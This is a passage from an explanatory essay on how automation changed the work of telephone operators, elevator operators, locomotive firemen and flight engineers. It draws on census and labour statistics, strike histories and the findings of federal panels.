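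Dial itself did little to create jobs for young women. It did not increase their employment in other telephone-company jobs or at private switchboards. AT&T typically used the cost of the equipment to justify higher rates, so dial did not make telephone service cheaper. It saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. Electricity and motor vehicles were changing other industries in the same decades, but the numbers of electricians, car mechanics and truck drivers did not rise particularly fast after cutovers to dial.

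Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers probably found new work for the young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had proposed a similar theory, in which automation makes workers easier to hire and so gives firms a reason to create new tasks for them. For example, a doctor who previously could not compete with the telephone company for staff might now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, and "medical stenographer" did become a job title in this period.

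The best evidence for the theory is that most of the growth in secretarial jobs after cutovers came in local industries that had not previously employed secretaries or typists. But secretarial work replaced only about a third of the lost operator jobs. Restaurant work replaced more than half, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no similar spread of restaurant jobs into new industries. They also define new work more loosely than Autor and colleagues, who counted new job titles. Feigenbaum and Gross count a familiar job as new when it first appears in an industry in a particular city. New work probably explains part of the recovery, and growth in ordinary jobs explains the rest.

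The recovery was weaker in some places. Employment of young women fell after a cutover in the cities hit hardest by the first years of the Depression, and it fell further where the local slump was worse. Results were also worse in manufacturing cities. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that factories there mostly employed men, so these cities were less likely to create new office work for women.

Young operators also had better access to other jobs than many workers did. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940, and the white women it hired could also get jobs in offices and shops that discriminated against others. Workers with fewer alternatives might have found it harder to replace the lost jobs.

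### More operators after dial than before

As dial telephones spread, the operator workforce grew older. The telephone industry employed about 108,000 young, white, American-born women as operators in 1930, but only about 42,000 in 1940. The number of other operators, most of them older women, rose from about 74,000 to 110,000 over the same decade. The share of operators who were married rose from 23% to 40%.

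Meanwhile, the number of operators outside the telephone companies was growing. Large firms, hotels and hospitals had their own switchboards, where an operator answered outside calls and connected them to the right extension. These employers had about 2,400 operators in 1910, most of them men, and about 41,000 in 1940, most of them women.

The national total for all industries comes from the Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* and its accompanying tables of detailed occupations. For recent years, the main source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) report *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and later rounds of the same survey, including May 2005 and May 2011. WageDex's *Telephone Operators Salary*, a page on a commercial website, reproduces BLS figures up to May 2025. The BLS survey counts telephone operators separately from switchboard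 operators, a category that includes answering services.

| Year | Telephone operators | Switchboard operators | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | – | – | 19,000 | Census Bureau |
| 1910 | – | – | 98,000 | Census Bureau |
| 1920 | – | – | 190,000 | Census Bureau |
| 1930 | – | – | 249,000 | Census Bureau |
| 1940 | – | – | 214,000 | Census Bureau |
| 1950 | – | – | 375,000 | Census Bureau |
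| 1960 | – | – | 372,000 | Census Bureau |
| 1970 | – | – | 420,000 | Census Bureau |
| 2002 | 46,420 | 226,890 | 273,310 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2005 | 29,290 | 194,980 | 224,270 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2011 | 14,890 | – | – | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2020 | 4,630 | – | – | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2025 | 3,430 | 34,280 | 37,710 | WageDex |

The two halves of the table are not strictly comparable. The census asked people their occupation and included the unemployed, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers about their staff and leaves out the self-employed. The census figures are also higher than Feigenbaum and Gross's counts, which total about 205,000 for 1930. Neither difference is large enough to change the pattern.

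The highest count of operators is for 1970, when the country had more than twice as many as in 1920. That was half a century after AT&T opened its first dial exchange. Operators' share of the workforce peaked earlier. It was about 6.4 per 1,000 workers in 1950 and a little over 5 per 1,000 in 1970.

The telephone companies' own operators may also have peaked earlier. ETHW reports that the number of AT&T operators peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s. That figure is hard to reconcile with the census total of 375,000 for 1950, because it would leave few operators at independent companies and private switchboards. If the date of that peak is roughly right, private switchboards must account for much of the later growth.

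By 1940, 60% of AT&T's telephones were already on dial, though popular accounts often treat the operators of the 1950s as the workforce that dial replaced. A March 2026 Semafor commentary, for example, describes 340,000 workers of that decade plugging in cords to connect callers. Some operators in the 1950s did still work in manual exchanges, but others handled long-distance calls, enquiries or an employer's private switchboard. In the terms of the staffing rule, the work that still needed an operator had grown faster than machines were removing it.

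In *Goodbye, Operator*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Price (2019) notes that operators kept their jobs for decades after automatic switching arrived. This was true of the occupation nationally, but many individual women lost their jobs when their city converted to automatic switching, and they did not benefit when a hotel or hospital elsewhere hired someone new.

### Machines take over the remaining calls

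Long-distance calls had needed operators partly because someone had to choose a route and record the charge. In November 1951 AT&T let customers in Englewood, New Jersey, dial distant cities directly by adding a three-digit area code. Switches found the route, and other equipment recorded the details for the bill. Where the equipment could not identify the caller's line, an operator still came on for a few seconds, but only to ask for the caller's number and key it in.

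Direct distance dialling spread over the next two decades and left operators with calls that required a conversation, such as collect calls, calls to a named person, and calls charged to another number. From 1969 AT&T introduced computerised consoles for these calls. The operator spoke to the caller and pressed keys to show who would pay, and the computer timed the call and recorded the charge.

Automation eventually replaced even some of the conversation between operators and callers. Customers with calling cards became able to key in their own card numbers. In the early 1990s, AT&T introduced speech recognition that let callers say "collect" or "calling card" and complete many calls without an operator.

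Directory assistance changed in a similar way. Operators first looked up numbers in printed directories, and later on a computer. Companies then had a recorded voice read out the number, which freed the operator for the next caller a few seconds sooner. They later used speech recognition to handle many of the requests. People came to do much of the remaining lookup themselves, with web searches and the contact lists in their mobile phones.

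By 2002 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' description of a telephone operator's job no longer included connecting ordinary calls. It listed looking up numbers, arranging special billing, giving refunds for wrong numbers or bad connections, helping in emergencies, and helping children and people with disabilities make calls. Almost all of these had been side tasks or exceptions when operators still switched local calls.

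This remaining work then disappeared much faster than the original job had. The national number of operators fell 14% between 1930 and 1940, while AT&T raised the share of its telephones on dial from 32% to 60%. The number of telephone operators in the narrower modern sense fell 68% between 2002 and 2011, and by 2025 it was 93% below its 2002 level. The number of switchboard operators fell 85% between 2002 and 2025. These counts do not measure how much of the decline since 2002 was due to speech recognition and how much to mobile phones, the internet or lower demand for answering services.

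The occupation is now so small that sampling error makes recent year-to-year changes in employment unreliable. The estimated number of operators rose from 3,870 in 2021 to 4,600 in 2023 before falling again, but the 2023 estimate has a standard error of about 6%.

Most remaining telephone operators do not work for telephone companies. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, general hospitals employed 1,080 of them in May 2023, and doctors' offices employed 790. Telecommunications companies employed 550, slightly more than hotels did.

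The tasks that WageDex lists for the occupation, taken from a federal database, include monitoring automated systems for collect calls and stepping in when a caller needs help. This is supervisory work in Sheridan's sense, and it is much closer to the old operator's work than repairing dial switches was. But it is one of many tasks in an occupation of about 3,400 people.

There is also little sign that the remaining work is more highly skilled. Feigenbaum and Gross describe telephone operating before the Second World War as a middle-skill job for a young woman. Today it requires a high school diploma and short on-the-job training, and its median pay of $41,740 is higher than in only 14% of US occupations. Between 2019 and 2025, median pay for operators rose by 17%, while pay in the typical occupation rose by about 25%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of operators to fall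 by another 27.5% between 2024 and 2034, to about 2,900.

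## Elevator operators, 1890s–1970s

The number of elevator operators, like the number of telephone operators, peaked long after engineers had built machines that could work without them. By the 1890s inventors had patented push-button elevators that passengers could operate themselves, but the number of operators in the United States kept rising until about 1950, when the census counted 97,000. Automatic elevators eventually left these operators with almost nothing to do, while telephone operators still handled long-distance calls and other difficult cases after the switch to dial exchanges.

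### Driving a car by hand

Passengers called out the floor they wanted, and the operator drove the car there with a lever called the car switch. In early electric elevators, the lever controlled the car's direction and how quickly it sped up and slowed down. Stopping took the most judgement, because the operator had to return the lever to neutral at the right distance from the landing. Otherwise the car would stop several inches too high or too low.

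The operator also opened and closed the doors by hand and had to watch for people rushing to get in. In a radio report by Henn (2015), the elevator historian Lee Gray describes businessmen jumping across the gap into a car that was already leaving. If one of them tripped and fell halfway in, the operator might not be able to stop in time.

Large buildings had banks of four to eight cars, and a starter in the lobby sent them off at regular intervals to keep them from bunching together. The starter also managed the operators, because each could decide whether to stop for a waiting passenger or go past with a full car. *Woolworth Building Elevators* describes a dispatcher in the New York building who did this from a balcony on the main floor, using a board of lamps that showed where each car was. An early text quoted in Elevator World's *Elevator Car Equipment in the Early 20th Century* claimed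 that a proper signal system improved the service of three elevators more than adding a fourth would.

### Push buttons for small buildings

The first push-button elevators still needed some skill. John Clark, a Boston engineer, patented a system in 1886 in which the user held down an "up" or "down" button and released it at the right floor. Andrew Coyle's 1891 design had a button for each floor, and a single press sent the car there and stopped it. Cyprien Mailloux, an electrical engineer, wrote in an 1895 patent that his system was meant for "unskilled persons" and was especially suitable for private houses. Gray's series in Elevator World, *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, describes all three.

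Early push-button elevators did not threaten operators' jobs in tall buildings. They answered only one call at a time, so one passenger or group had the car to itself until the trip was over. They could stop level with the floor only if they ran fairly slowly. Passengers also had to open and close the doors themselves at both ends of the trip.

### Signal control in the 1920s

In the early 1920s, engineers made fast elevators stop accurately by adding a second motor that moved the car slowly over the last few inches. Otis, the leading American manufacturer, combined this with automatic stopping in a system called signal control. Nichols's *The Evolution of Elevators* dates the system to 1924, and the company's engineers filed their main patents in 1925.

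The operator of a signal-control car pressed buttons for the floors passengers called out, closed the doors and started the car with a small lever. The car then stopped by itself at those floors and wherever someone was waiting to travel in the same direction. A version for department stores stopped at every floor, which left the operator free to announce the goods on sale there.

| Task | Hand control | Signal control, 1920s | Operatorless, 1950s |
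|---|---|---|---|
| Register passengers' floors | Operator remembers them | Operator presses buttons | Passengers press buttons |
| Stop for people waiting | Operator | Machine | Machine |
| Slow down and stop level | Operator | Machine | Machine |
| Open the doors | Operator | Machine, if the doors had power | Machine |
| Close the doors and start | Operator | Operator, with a lever | Machine |
| Pass floors when full | Operator | Operator, with a switch | Machine |
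| Send cars from the lobby | Starter | Starter or timing equipment | Machine |

Signal control changed the operator from a driver into something close to a supervisor in Sheridan's sense. The operator entered the destinations, watched the doors and passengers, and could use switches to stop the car in an emergency, run it at half speed, reverse it or make it skip floors. This role needed less skill than driving because the machine now controlled the stops. It also made the operator easier to replace, since passengers could press the floor buttons themselves.

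According to Elevator World, the Otis team that filed its first signal-control patents in February 1925 applied that May for a patent on a version that needed no operator. Otis sold both kinds, and in 1926 it advertised signal control as an advance comparable to the dial telephone. The operatorless version appealed to apartment-house owners mainly because it saved wages. An Otis employee estimated in 1927 that a building with two elevators running day and night needed four operators, who together cost about $4,000 a year.

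Some owners chose a compromise called dual control. An operator drove the car during the morning, noon and evening rush hours, and passengers used push buttons the rest of the time. The building then needed only one part-time operator.

Doors remained a problem. In a later part of *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, Gray notes that Otis put power-operated doors on cars with operators but not on those that passengers ran themselves. Gray suggests that the power doors of the time may have been unsafe with nobody watching them. Manual doors would have slowed traffic in a busy office building.

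Nichols, who worked for Otis, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. Passengers had been running elevators in apartment houses for decades, so he must mean the first of the modern kind. According to an advertisement by Otis (1960), the company also announced a door in 1950 that detected passengers electronically and reversed before touching them. Automatic elevators did exist in 1900, as is often said, but only small, slow ones, and a complete substitute for the operator in a busy office tower came much later.

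### Replacing the starter

Manufacturers automated the starter's work over the same decades. *Elevator Traffic Jams*, a New York Times report that a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in June 1927, describes a building on lower Broadway where a clock timed the cars to leave the ground floor every 30 seconds. A white light signaled the operator to start up, a red one signaled the operator to start down, and a green one showed where the car should be halfway. The starter watched the dials and gave special orders when the ground floor needed them. In many other buildings, electric starting signals had already made the starter a "figurehead", and some buildings had abolished the job.

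In 1929 Frank Lewis of Westinghouse, Otis's main rival, applied for a patent on a bank of elevators that would run without attendants. The patent, Lewis (1934), *Elevator Control System*, shows that manufacturers were working to eliminate attendants from large installations well before the Second World War.

To replace the starter completely, a control system had to decide which car should answer each call. Barney's *The History of Lift Traffic Control* describes how engineers did this with electrical relays. The simplest method gave each call to the best-placed car and kept checking that choice until a car arrived. Another divided the building into sectors and assigned one car to each. A third gave a sector higher priority the longer someone there had been waiting.

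Later systems put the dispatcher's judgement into a formula. Passengers enter their destination before they board, and the computer works out what it would cost to give the new call to each car. For car *K*, the cost is

NJT(*K*) − JT(*K*),

where JT(*K*) is the total waiting and riding time of all the passengers already assigned to that car, and NJT(*K*) is the total if it takes the new passenger as well. Suppose car A would make the new passenger wait 70 seconds and ride for 20, without delaying anyone else. Its cost is 90. Car B would arrive after 40 seconds and also take 20 to make the trip, but the extra stops would delay its other passengers by 60 seconds between them. Its cost is 120, so the computer chooses A.

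A version proposed in 1970 adds a penalty for long waits. In Barney's example, the penalty is 300 plus 10 for each second above the limit. If the limit is 60 seconds, car A's cost rises by 400, to 490, and the computer sends car B instead. No starter with a lamp board could have made this calculation for every call. But manufacturers did not put such a system into even partial use until 1990, long after simpler controls had replaced the starter.

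Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, thought elevators without operators were impractical in busy office buildings, and in 1950 applied for a patent on the "Telestarter", which put a television camera and a two-way speaker in each car. Operators at a console, preferably on the first floor, would ask passengers where they were going, press the buttons and send the cars off. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes the proposal but mentions no building that installed it. If one person could have run several cars, most operators would still have lost their jobs, even though people would have kept doing the work.

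A little supervision survived as part of other jobs. Passengers in a stopped car could ring an alarm bell or, in some systems, talk to an engineer through a speaker. By 1963 some New York apartment houses had cameras in their elevators, and the doorman watched the screens in the lobby. There was too little of this work to employ a person for each car, or even for each bank of cars.

### Why operators stayed so long

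Many passengers distrusted a car with nobody driving it. Gray told Henn that people walked into early automatic elevators, looked for the operator and walked out again. Manufacturers were still working on the problem in the 1950s. In 1954 Westinghouse installed a recorded voice in one of the ten automatic elevators in New York's National Distillers Building. It asked passengers to press a button and told them what to do if they had stopped the car by mistake. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a New Yorker article from that year that said owners were putting operators in new automatic cars until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons themselves, so these operators' supervisory role was temporary from the start.

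Some passengers also feared other passengers. Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), a news report, describes young women in New York who waited to board until half a dozen people were inside. An operator had offered some protection, although according to the report the police had no figures showing an increase in crime.

Operators also served passengers by announcing departments in shops, giving directions and getting to know tenants. Not everyone valued this service. An architectural magazine complained in 1926 of operators who loafed in hallways or forgot to stop, and the New Yorker's writer preferred a talking elevator to an operator who told jokes and sold sweepstakes tickets. Service is probably a better explanation for why luxury shops kept operators than for why ordinary office buildings did.

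The cost of conversion also mattered to owners of existing buildings. In 1963 the Empire State Building employed 100 operators for its 74 elevators. Its managers planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic ones, dismiss 65 operators and recover the money within five years. That implies saving about $6,150 a year for each operator dismissed, compared with the $1,000 that Otis's 1927 estimate implies for an apartment-house operator. Overall prices had less than doubled over those years, so operators had become much more expensive to keep, although the two kinds of building are very different and the later figure may include savings other than wages.

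None of these reasons fully explains the delay. Tenants of apartment houses had accepted push buttons in the 1920s, so fear alone probably did not keep operators in offices for another thirty years. Safe automatic doors and controls for heavy traffic arrived only around 1950, and owners then had to replace equipment that still worked.

### The strike of 1945

On 24 September 1945, elevator operators, doormen, porters and other building workers in Manhattan went on strike after a long dispute over whether owners would accept a War Labor Board panel's contract recommendations. The first reports, such as the Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945), counted 11,000 strikers. The historian Joshua Freeman puts the number at 15,000 in *Working-Class New York*.

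More than a million and a half people could not or would not go to work. Some refused to climb dozens of flights of stairs, and about 250,000 members of the clothing unions refused to cross a picket line. Freeman cites an estimate that the strike did $100 million in damage to the economy. After five days, Governor Thomas Dewey pressed both sides to accept an arbitrator, whose terms favoured the strikers. According to the union's own history, 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*, the strike ended with a ten-year peace agreement.

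A popular account says this strike led to the automatic elevator. Henn's report, for example, moves directly from the strike to building owners who "demanded a change" and an industry that set out to win over the public. It also describes the $100 million as lost taxes, while Freeman gives it as the total economic loss.

The order of events does not support the claim that the strike caused automation. Otis had designed an operatorless system twenty years before the strike, and Westinghouse had applied for its patent sixteen years before it. Owners had also faced such strikes before. A building-service strike in March 1936 lasted 15 days, according to a later article in Time. Pessimists Archive's *Thousands Walk as Strike Ties Up All Rockefeller Center Elevators* (1943) reports that a sudden walkout by 250 operators and mechanics in July 1943 stopped all 195 elevators in Rockefeller Center.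 Neither strike led to a rapid conversion.

The 1945 strike in New York was probably not the main cause of automation, because the city was neither the first nor the fastest to automate. The first modern installation was in Dallas, and manufacturers in 1953 considered Chicago the leader in fully automatic office elevators. The Empire State Building did not begin converting until December 1963. Between 1950 and 1970, the number of operators fell by 55% in New York, according to Freeman, and by 62% nationally, according to the census.

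The strike could still have had some influence on automation. It showed owners how much a stoppage could cost, and the terms that ended it favoured the workers, which would have made operators more expensive. Manufacturers sold across the country, so a New York strike could also have encouraged them to develop equipment that owners elsewhere bought first. But employers also responded to the strikes of that period through legislation. Parziale (2021), a thesis on the elevator and dock strikes, emphasises employers' success in obtaining the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted sympathy strikes and mass picketing. The strike probably strengthened an existing reason to automate, but safe doors, better controls and rising wages explain the timing better.

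### Unions and the loss of jobs

When a Philadelphia newspaper reported on the Telestarter in December 1952, operators there thought it would be "many, many years" before automatic elevators took their jobs.

Local 65 of the operators' union in Chicago was more worried. It represented 4,000 operators and starters, and in 1953 it began a campaign against automatic elevators (Pessimists Archive, *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators*, 1953). The union's president, Martin Dwyer, told tenants that automation would not lower their rent. He also argued that operators could have prevented robberies, assaults and murders in apartment houses, and pointed out that they carried badges and had certain police powers.

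The appeal depended on tenants caring enough to put pressure on their landlords. New York's subway workers were in a stronger position because most worked for a single public employer. When the Transit Authority planned to test a train without a crew in 1961, their union threatened a strike and won a contract that kept a motorman on board during the trial. The Authority later abandoned the train because it saved less money than expected. Elevator operators were spread over thousands of buildings, and each owner could decide separately to convert to automatic elevators. Freeman credits their New York union with some success in winning termination pay, pensions and retraining, but the union could not stop the job losses.

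The number of operators in New York is uncertain. In November 1963 Thomas Shortman, president of the building workers' union, estimated that it had dropped from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000, and predicted that the occupation would disappear from the city within a decade. Freeman reports that it fell from just over 24,000 in 1950 to 11,000 in 1970. Either the two figures for 1950 count different groups or one of them is wrong. By both counts, the city lost more than half its operators.

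The Census Bureau's national counts include operators who were looking for work.

| Year | Elevator operators | Per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 13,000 | 4.5 |
| 1910 | 25,000 | 6.7 |
| 1920 | 41,000 | 9.7 |
| 1930 | 68,000 | 14.0 |
| 1940 | 87,000 | 16.8 |
| 1950 | 97,000 | 16.4 |
| 1960 | 77,000 | 11.3 |
| 1970 | 37,000 | 4.6 |

The number of elevator operators more than doubled between 1920 and 1940, while signal control was making the work simpler. Taller buildings were going up, with more elevators, and each car still needed an operator. Once cars ran without one, further construction created no new operator jobs, because almost no exceptions were left for a person to handle.

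### What became of the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross could follow individual telephone operators from one census to the next, but the evidence on elevator operators is mainly totals. The number of elevator operators nationally fell by about 2% a year in the 1950s and 7% a year in the 1960s. Retirements and resignations could have accounted for most of the earlier decline, but are less likely to have accounted for most of the later one. Individual buildings also cut jobs much more suddenly. The Empire State Building, for example, planned to dismiss 65 of its 100 operators.

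Other jobs in buildings grew during the 1960s. Using the same job categories for both years, the number of janitors in the United States rose from 785,000 in 1960 to 1.3 million in 1970, and the number of guards, watchmen and doorkeepers rose from 259,000 to 329,000. Some operators may have moved into these jobs with the same employer, but it is impossible to tell from the totals how many did or what they were paid.

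The New York operators' union outlasted the job of elevator operator. Striking elevator operators founded Local 32B in 1934, and in 1976 it was the largest local in its national union, with 42,801 members, according to the Reuther Library's *Local 32B Headquarters, 1954* (2008). It had always represented other building workers too, whose jobs remained.

A few operators still work today. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* describes one who runs a hand-operated 1926 car in a Minneapolis building three days a week, and attendants at the Churchill Downs racecourse who greet visitors and discreetly check their wristbands. New York's transit agency drew protests when it announced plans to reassign about two dozen operators at five of its deepest subway stations.

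### The only occupation lost to automation

The elevator operator is well known among economists because Bessen found it was the only occupation in the 1950 census to disappear largely through automation. Bessen's paper counts 271 occupations, but Quartz and other outlets reported 270. According to Fox News' *Machines Have Only Completely Stolen One US Occupation Since 1950*, 32 occupations disappeared because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete. That leaves 232 of the 270 still in existence.

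To make the count, Bessen used a research database that matches the 1950 occupations to the census categories of 1990 and 2010, then judged why each occupation missing from the later lists had declined. It was fairly clear that elevator operators declined because machines took over nearly all their work. Passengers took over only pressing the buttons, which is self-service, and people continued to ride elevators.

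The finding is a reason to be cautious about predictions that whole occupations will soon vanish. Bessen points out that the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne judged in 2013 that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants and bank loan officers. None of the 37 had been completely automated when Bessen's paper came out in 2016.

It is much weaker evidence about how many people lose their jobs, because it counts occupations rather than workers. An occupation that shrinks by 90% still counts as surviving, and telephone operators stayed in the statistics after most of their jobs had gone. Partial automation can also move work to another occupation, as Bessen acknowledges. For example, desktop publishing software let graphic designers lay out pages themselves, which created jobs for designers and eliminated jobs for typesetters.

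Some census categories are also so broad that they hide losses. In 1950 one category, for machine operatives "not elsewhere classified", covered 6.6 million people, about one worker in nine. The Census Bureau divided them by industry, not by the machine they ran. Elevator operators had their own category with only 97,000 workers, but a specialised factory job could disappear completely without removing an occupation from the list.

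Why an occupation disappeared also matters less to its workers than to the economist. Bessen counts telegraph operators as obsolete rather than automated, but they lost their jobs either way. In Charter's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*, Bessen uses the same count to argue that history gives grounds for optimism about AI. The count supports optimism about the survival of most occupations, but it would not include a typesetter or telegraph operator who lost a job to new technology among those who lost jobs to automation.

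## Locomotive firemen and flight engineers, 1930s–2025

Most building owners could dismiss an elevator operator as soon as the automatic elevator worked, but American railroads and airlines had less freedom. A union contract signed in 1937 kept a fireman on most diesel locomotives for 26 years, although a diesel has no fire to tend. A federal rule of 1948 kept a flight engineer on large airliners for 17 years, and union agreements at some airlines then kept a third crew member in the cockpit for up to 16 more. Machines took over the main task of both jobs, and the worker stayed on mainly to watch. Pilots also spend much of a flight watching automatic systems, but large passenger jets still carry at least two pilots.

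### A fireman without a fire

On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire and kept water in the boiler so that the engineer, who drove the train, had enough steam. He also kept watch from the left side of the cab, because the engineer sat on the right and could not see well past the boiler. Experienced firemen could become engineers. Diesel locomotives replaced the fire and boiler with a diesel engine and electric motors, which left the fireman only the job of keeping watch.

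Railroads began using diesels in freight yards in 1925 and on passenger trains in 1934, according to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), one of several panels that US presidents appointed to investigate the dispute over firemen. In the National Diesel Agreement of 1937, the railroads and the firemen's union agreed to require a fireman on every passenger train, and on freight and yard locomotives that weighed more than 90,000 pounds. Very few diesels were in service then, so the promise probably cost the railroads little at the time. An earlier panel, Emergency Board No. 154 (1963), did not know what, if anything, the railroads had received in return.

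Weight was easy to check but a poor guide to the amount of work in the cab. In late 1947 the union held a strike ballot on the Pennsylvania Railroad over three yard diesels that the company ran without firemen. Emergency Board No. 61 reported in 1948 that the locomotives weighed 88,000 pounds each.

By 1963 the fireman on a freight diesel watched from the left-hand window, passed signals to the engineer, and found and corrected faults in the locomotive. Emergency Board No. 154 noted that the railroads did not dispute the need for most of this work. They argued that the head brakeman, who also rode in the cab of a freight train, could share it with the engineer. They accepted the fireman on passenger diesels, which had only two men in the cab. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether watching was a separate job. In Garicano, Li and Wu's terms, the railroads considered the fireman's job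 a weak bundle.

### Fewer cabs

The agreement protected the fireman's place in each cab, but railroads could still reduce the number of cabs. The figures below cover the large railroads and come from Yabroff and Kelley's *Employment and Changing Occupational Patterns in the Railroad Industry*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin. The last two rows are sums of the bulletin's separate figures for freight, yard and passenger service.

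| Occupation | 1947 | 1955 | 1960 | Change, 1947–1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firemen, road freight | 30,410 | 20,058 | 16,471 | −46% |
| Firemen, yard | 21,374 | 19,213 | 17,969 | −16% |
| Firemen, passenger | 8,663 | 6,172 | 4,325 | −50% |
| All firemen | 60,447 | 45,443 | 38,765 | −36% |
| All engineers | 57,286 | 44,026 | 36,217 | −37% |

Every steam locomotive needed its own crew, but one crew could drive several diesels coupled together. Diesels also pulled longer and heavier trains, and the total distance run by passenger trains fell by half. Engineers lost jobs at almost the same rate as firemen, although nobody was proposing to run trains without engineers. Nearly all of the firemen's job losses up to 1960 therefore came from a fall in the number of crews rather than from removing firemen from crews.

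### The award of 1963

In November 1959 the railroads demanded the right to decide when to use firemen on freight and yard diesels. They also wanted to change many other working rules, and claimed that all these rules together wasted more than $500 million a year, according to Horowitz's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*.

Both sides agreed to put the question to a Presidential Railroad Commission, with five members each from the public, the railroads and the unions. After 96 days of hearings, it concluded in February 1962 that firemen were not essential enough to the safe and efficient running of freight and yard diesels to justify a rule requiring them. The railroads accepted the report, but the unions rejected it. Talks failed again, and in August 1963 Congress imposed arbitration to prevent a national rail strike, the first time it had done so.

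The arbitrators issued their award on 26 November 1963. They found no evidence for the common charge that railroads were paying firemen to do nothing, but decided that a freight train with a head brakeman in the cab did not usually need a fireman. The award let each railroad list the jobs it wanted to eliminate, and let the union veto 10% of the crews for reasons of safety or excessive work. A yard engine also needed a dead-man control, which stops the locomotive if the driver lets go, before it could run without a fireman. A federal appeals court quoted this condition in *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969).

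The firemen themselves fared better than their occupation. The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) reported that the railroads would dismiss only 3,500 of 40,000 firemen. Those dismissed would receive partial benefits while they looked for work. Most of the others could stay until they died, retired or resigned, or until their railroad offered them a comparable job.

Protection depended on seniority. In May 1963 Emergency Board No. 154 had proposed that firemen with at least ten years' service be allowed to stay or to choose retraining, severance pay or early retirement. Under the proposal, regular firemen with less service could stay until the railroad offered them a comparable job, and the railroad would then make up any loss of earnings for up to five years. Railroads could dismiss the newest recruits, on the grounds that they should have known the job might not last.

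By the time it expired on 31 March 1966, the railroads had eliminated about 18,000 jobs, or 60% of those the award covered. That far exceeds the 3,500 expected dismissals, so most of the jobs probably ended when a fireman left or moved to other work. About 20,000 firemen remained in 1970, a third of the number in 1947.

The union wanted most of the lost jobs back. It told Emergency Board No. 177 that accident rates had risen because there were fewer firemen, that engineers were under more stress without them, and that the railroads were running short of men to promote to engineer. The railroads replied that the accident figures had little or nothing to do with firemen. They also estimated that restoring the 18,000 jobs would cost $233 million a year, or about $13,000 per job.

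The board found the union's evidence too weak to overturn the conclusions of earlier panels. Its report doesn't include either side's accident figures, so it is poor evidence on whether firemen prevented accidents. The board recommended combining the fireman's and brakeman's work in a single new job and hiring no more firemen. Existing firemen would keep their jobs until they left.

### The third seat in the cockpit

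Flight engineers began as travelling mechanics. In 1933 Pan American started carrying a mechanic on some flights to make repairs in the air or at remote airfields, and in 1935 it made a flight engineer a regular crew member on its flying boats. On later airliners the engineer sat at a panel of dials and switches behind the pilots and managed the engines, fuel, electrical power, hydraulics and cabin pressure. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) gives a chronology of the job.

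Not every large airliner had such a panel. The four-engine DC-6 entered service in 1947 with a cockpit for two. After a series of accidents to four-engine aircraft, pilots and flight engineers told federal regulators that a third crew member was needed to cope with heavier traffic, more complex aircraft and constant radio calls. The airlines answered that domestic flights no longer required any of the engineer's old duties. The regulators sided with the unions. They again used weight as a proxy for workload, requiring a flight engineer from 1948 on every transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds.

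In April 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test that required manufacturers to show that their proposed crew could operate the aircraft safely. The DC-9 passed with a crew of two that year, and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

Union contracts then protected the third crew member's job where the regulation no longer did. In 1970 arbitrators required United Airlines to fly its 737s with three-person crews for the length of the next contract. A year later another arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to fly the same aircraft with two, because Aloha flew in light traffic and fair weather. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, struck in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and accepted the smaller crew in 1979. United kept three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

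Meanwhile, manufacturers were automating the flight engineer's work. Boeing designed the 757 and 767 so that automatic equipment would run the aircraft's systems, monitor them and report their condition to the pilots, partly on electronic screens. Boeing said this would be more reliable than a third crew member. The unions replied that much of the engineer's work would move to the two pilots, who would not always be able to see the information they needed.

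### The 1981 task force

In 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a longer DC-9 with a computerised flight guidance system, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force under an agreement that averted a pilots' walkout, The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reported. The task force's three members were McLucas, a former head of the FAA, and one official each from NASA and the Air Force.

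ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that a third person could look out for other aircraft, catch the pilots' mistakes, deal with interruptions and help if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines argued that automation left a third person with too little to do, and that a bored colleague could distract the pilots. They also thought two people coordinated better than three.

The task force of McLucas and colleagues found that aircraft with two-person crews, which made 42% of scheduled passenger departures in 1980, were about as safe as those with three. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the third crew member because the aircraft also differed in design and routes. In voluntary incident reports, crews of three strayed less often from their assigned altitudes and clearances. The task force gave these reports little weight because it found no matching difference in accidents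 or recorded violations.

It also cited a study of 17 approach and landing accidents, 12 of which involved crews of three. The third person had warned the pilot that the aircraft was off its path in only two of those 12. But the study included only flights that ended in accidents, so it would have left out any flight on which a flight engineer's warning prevented one.

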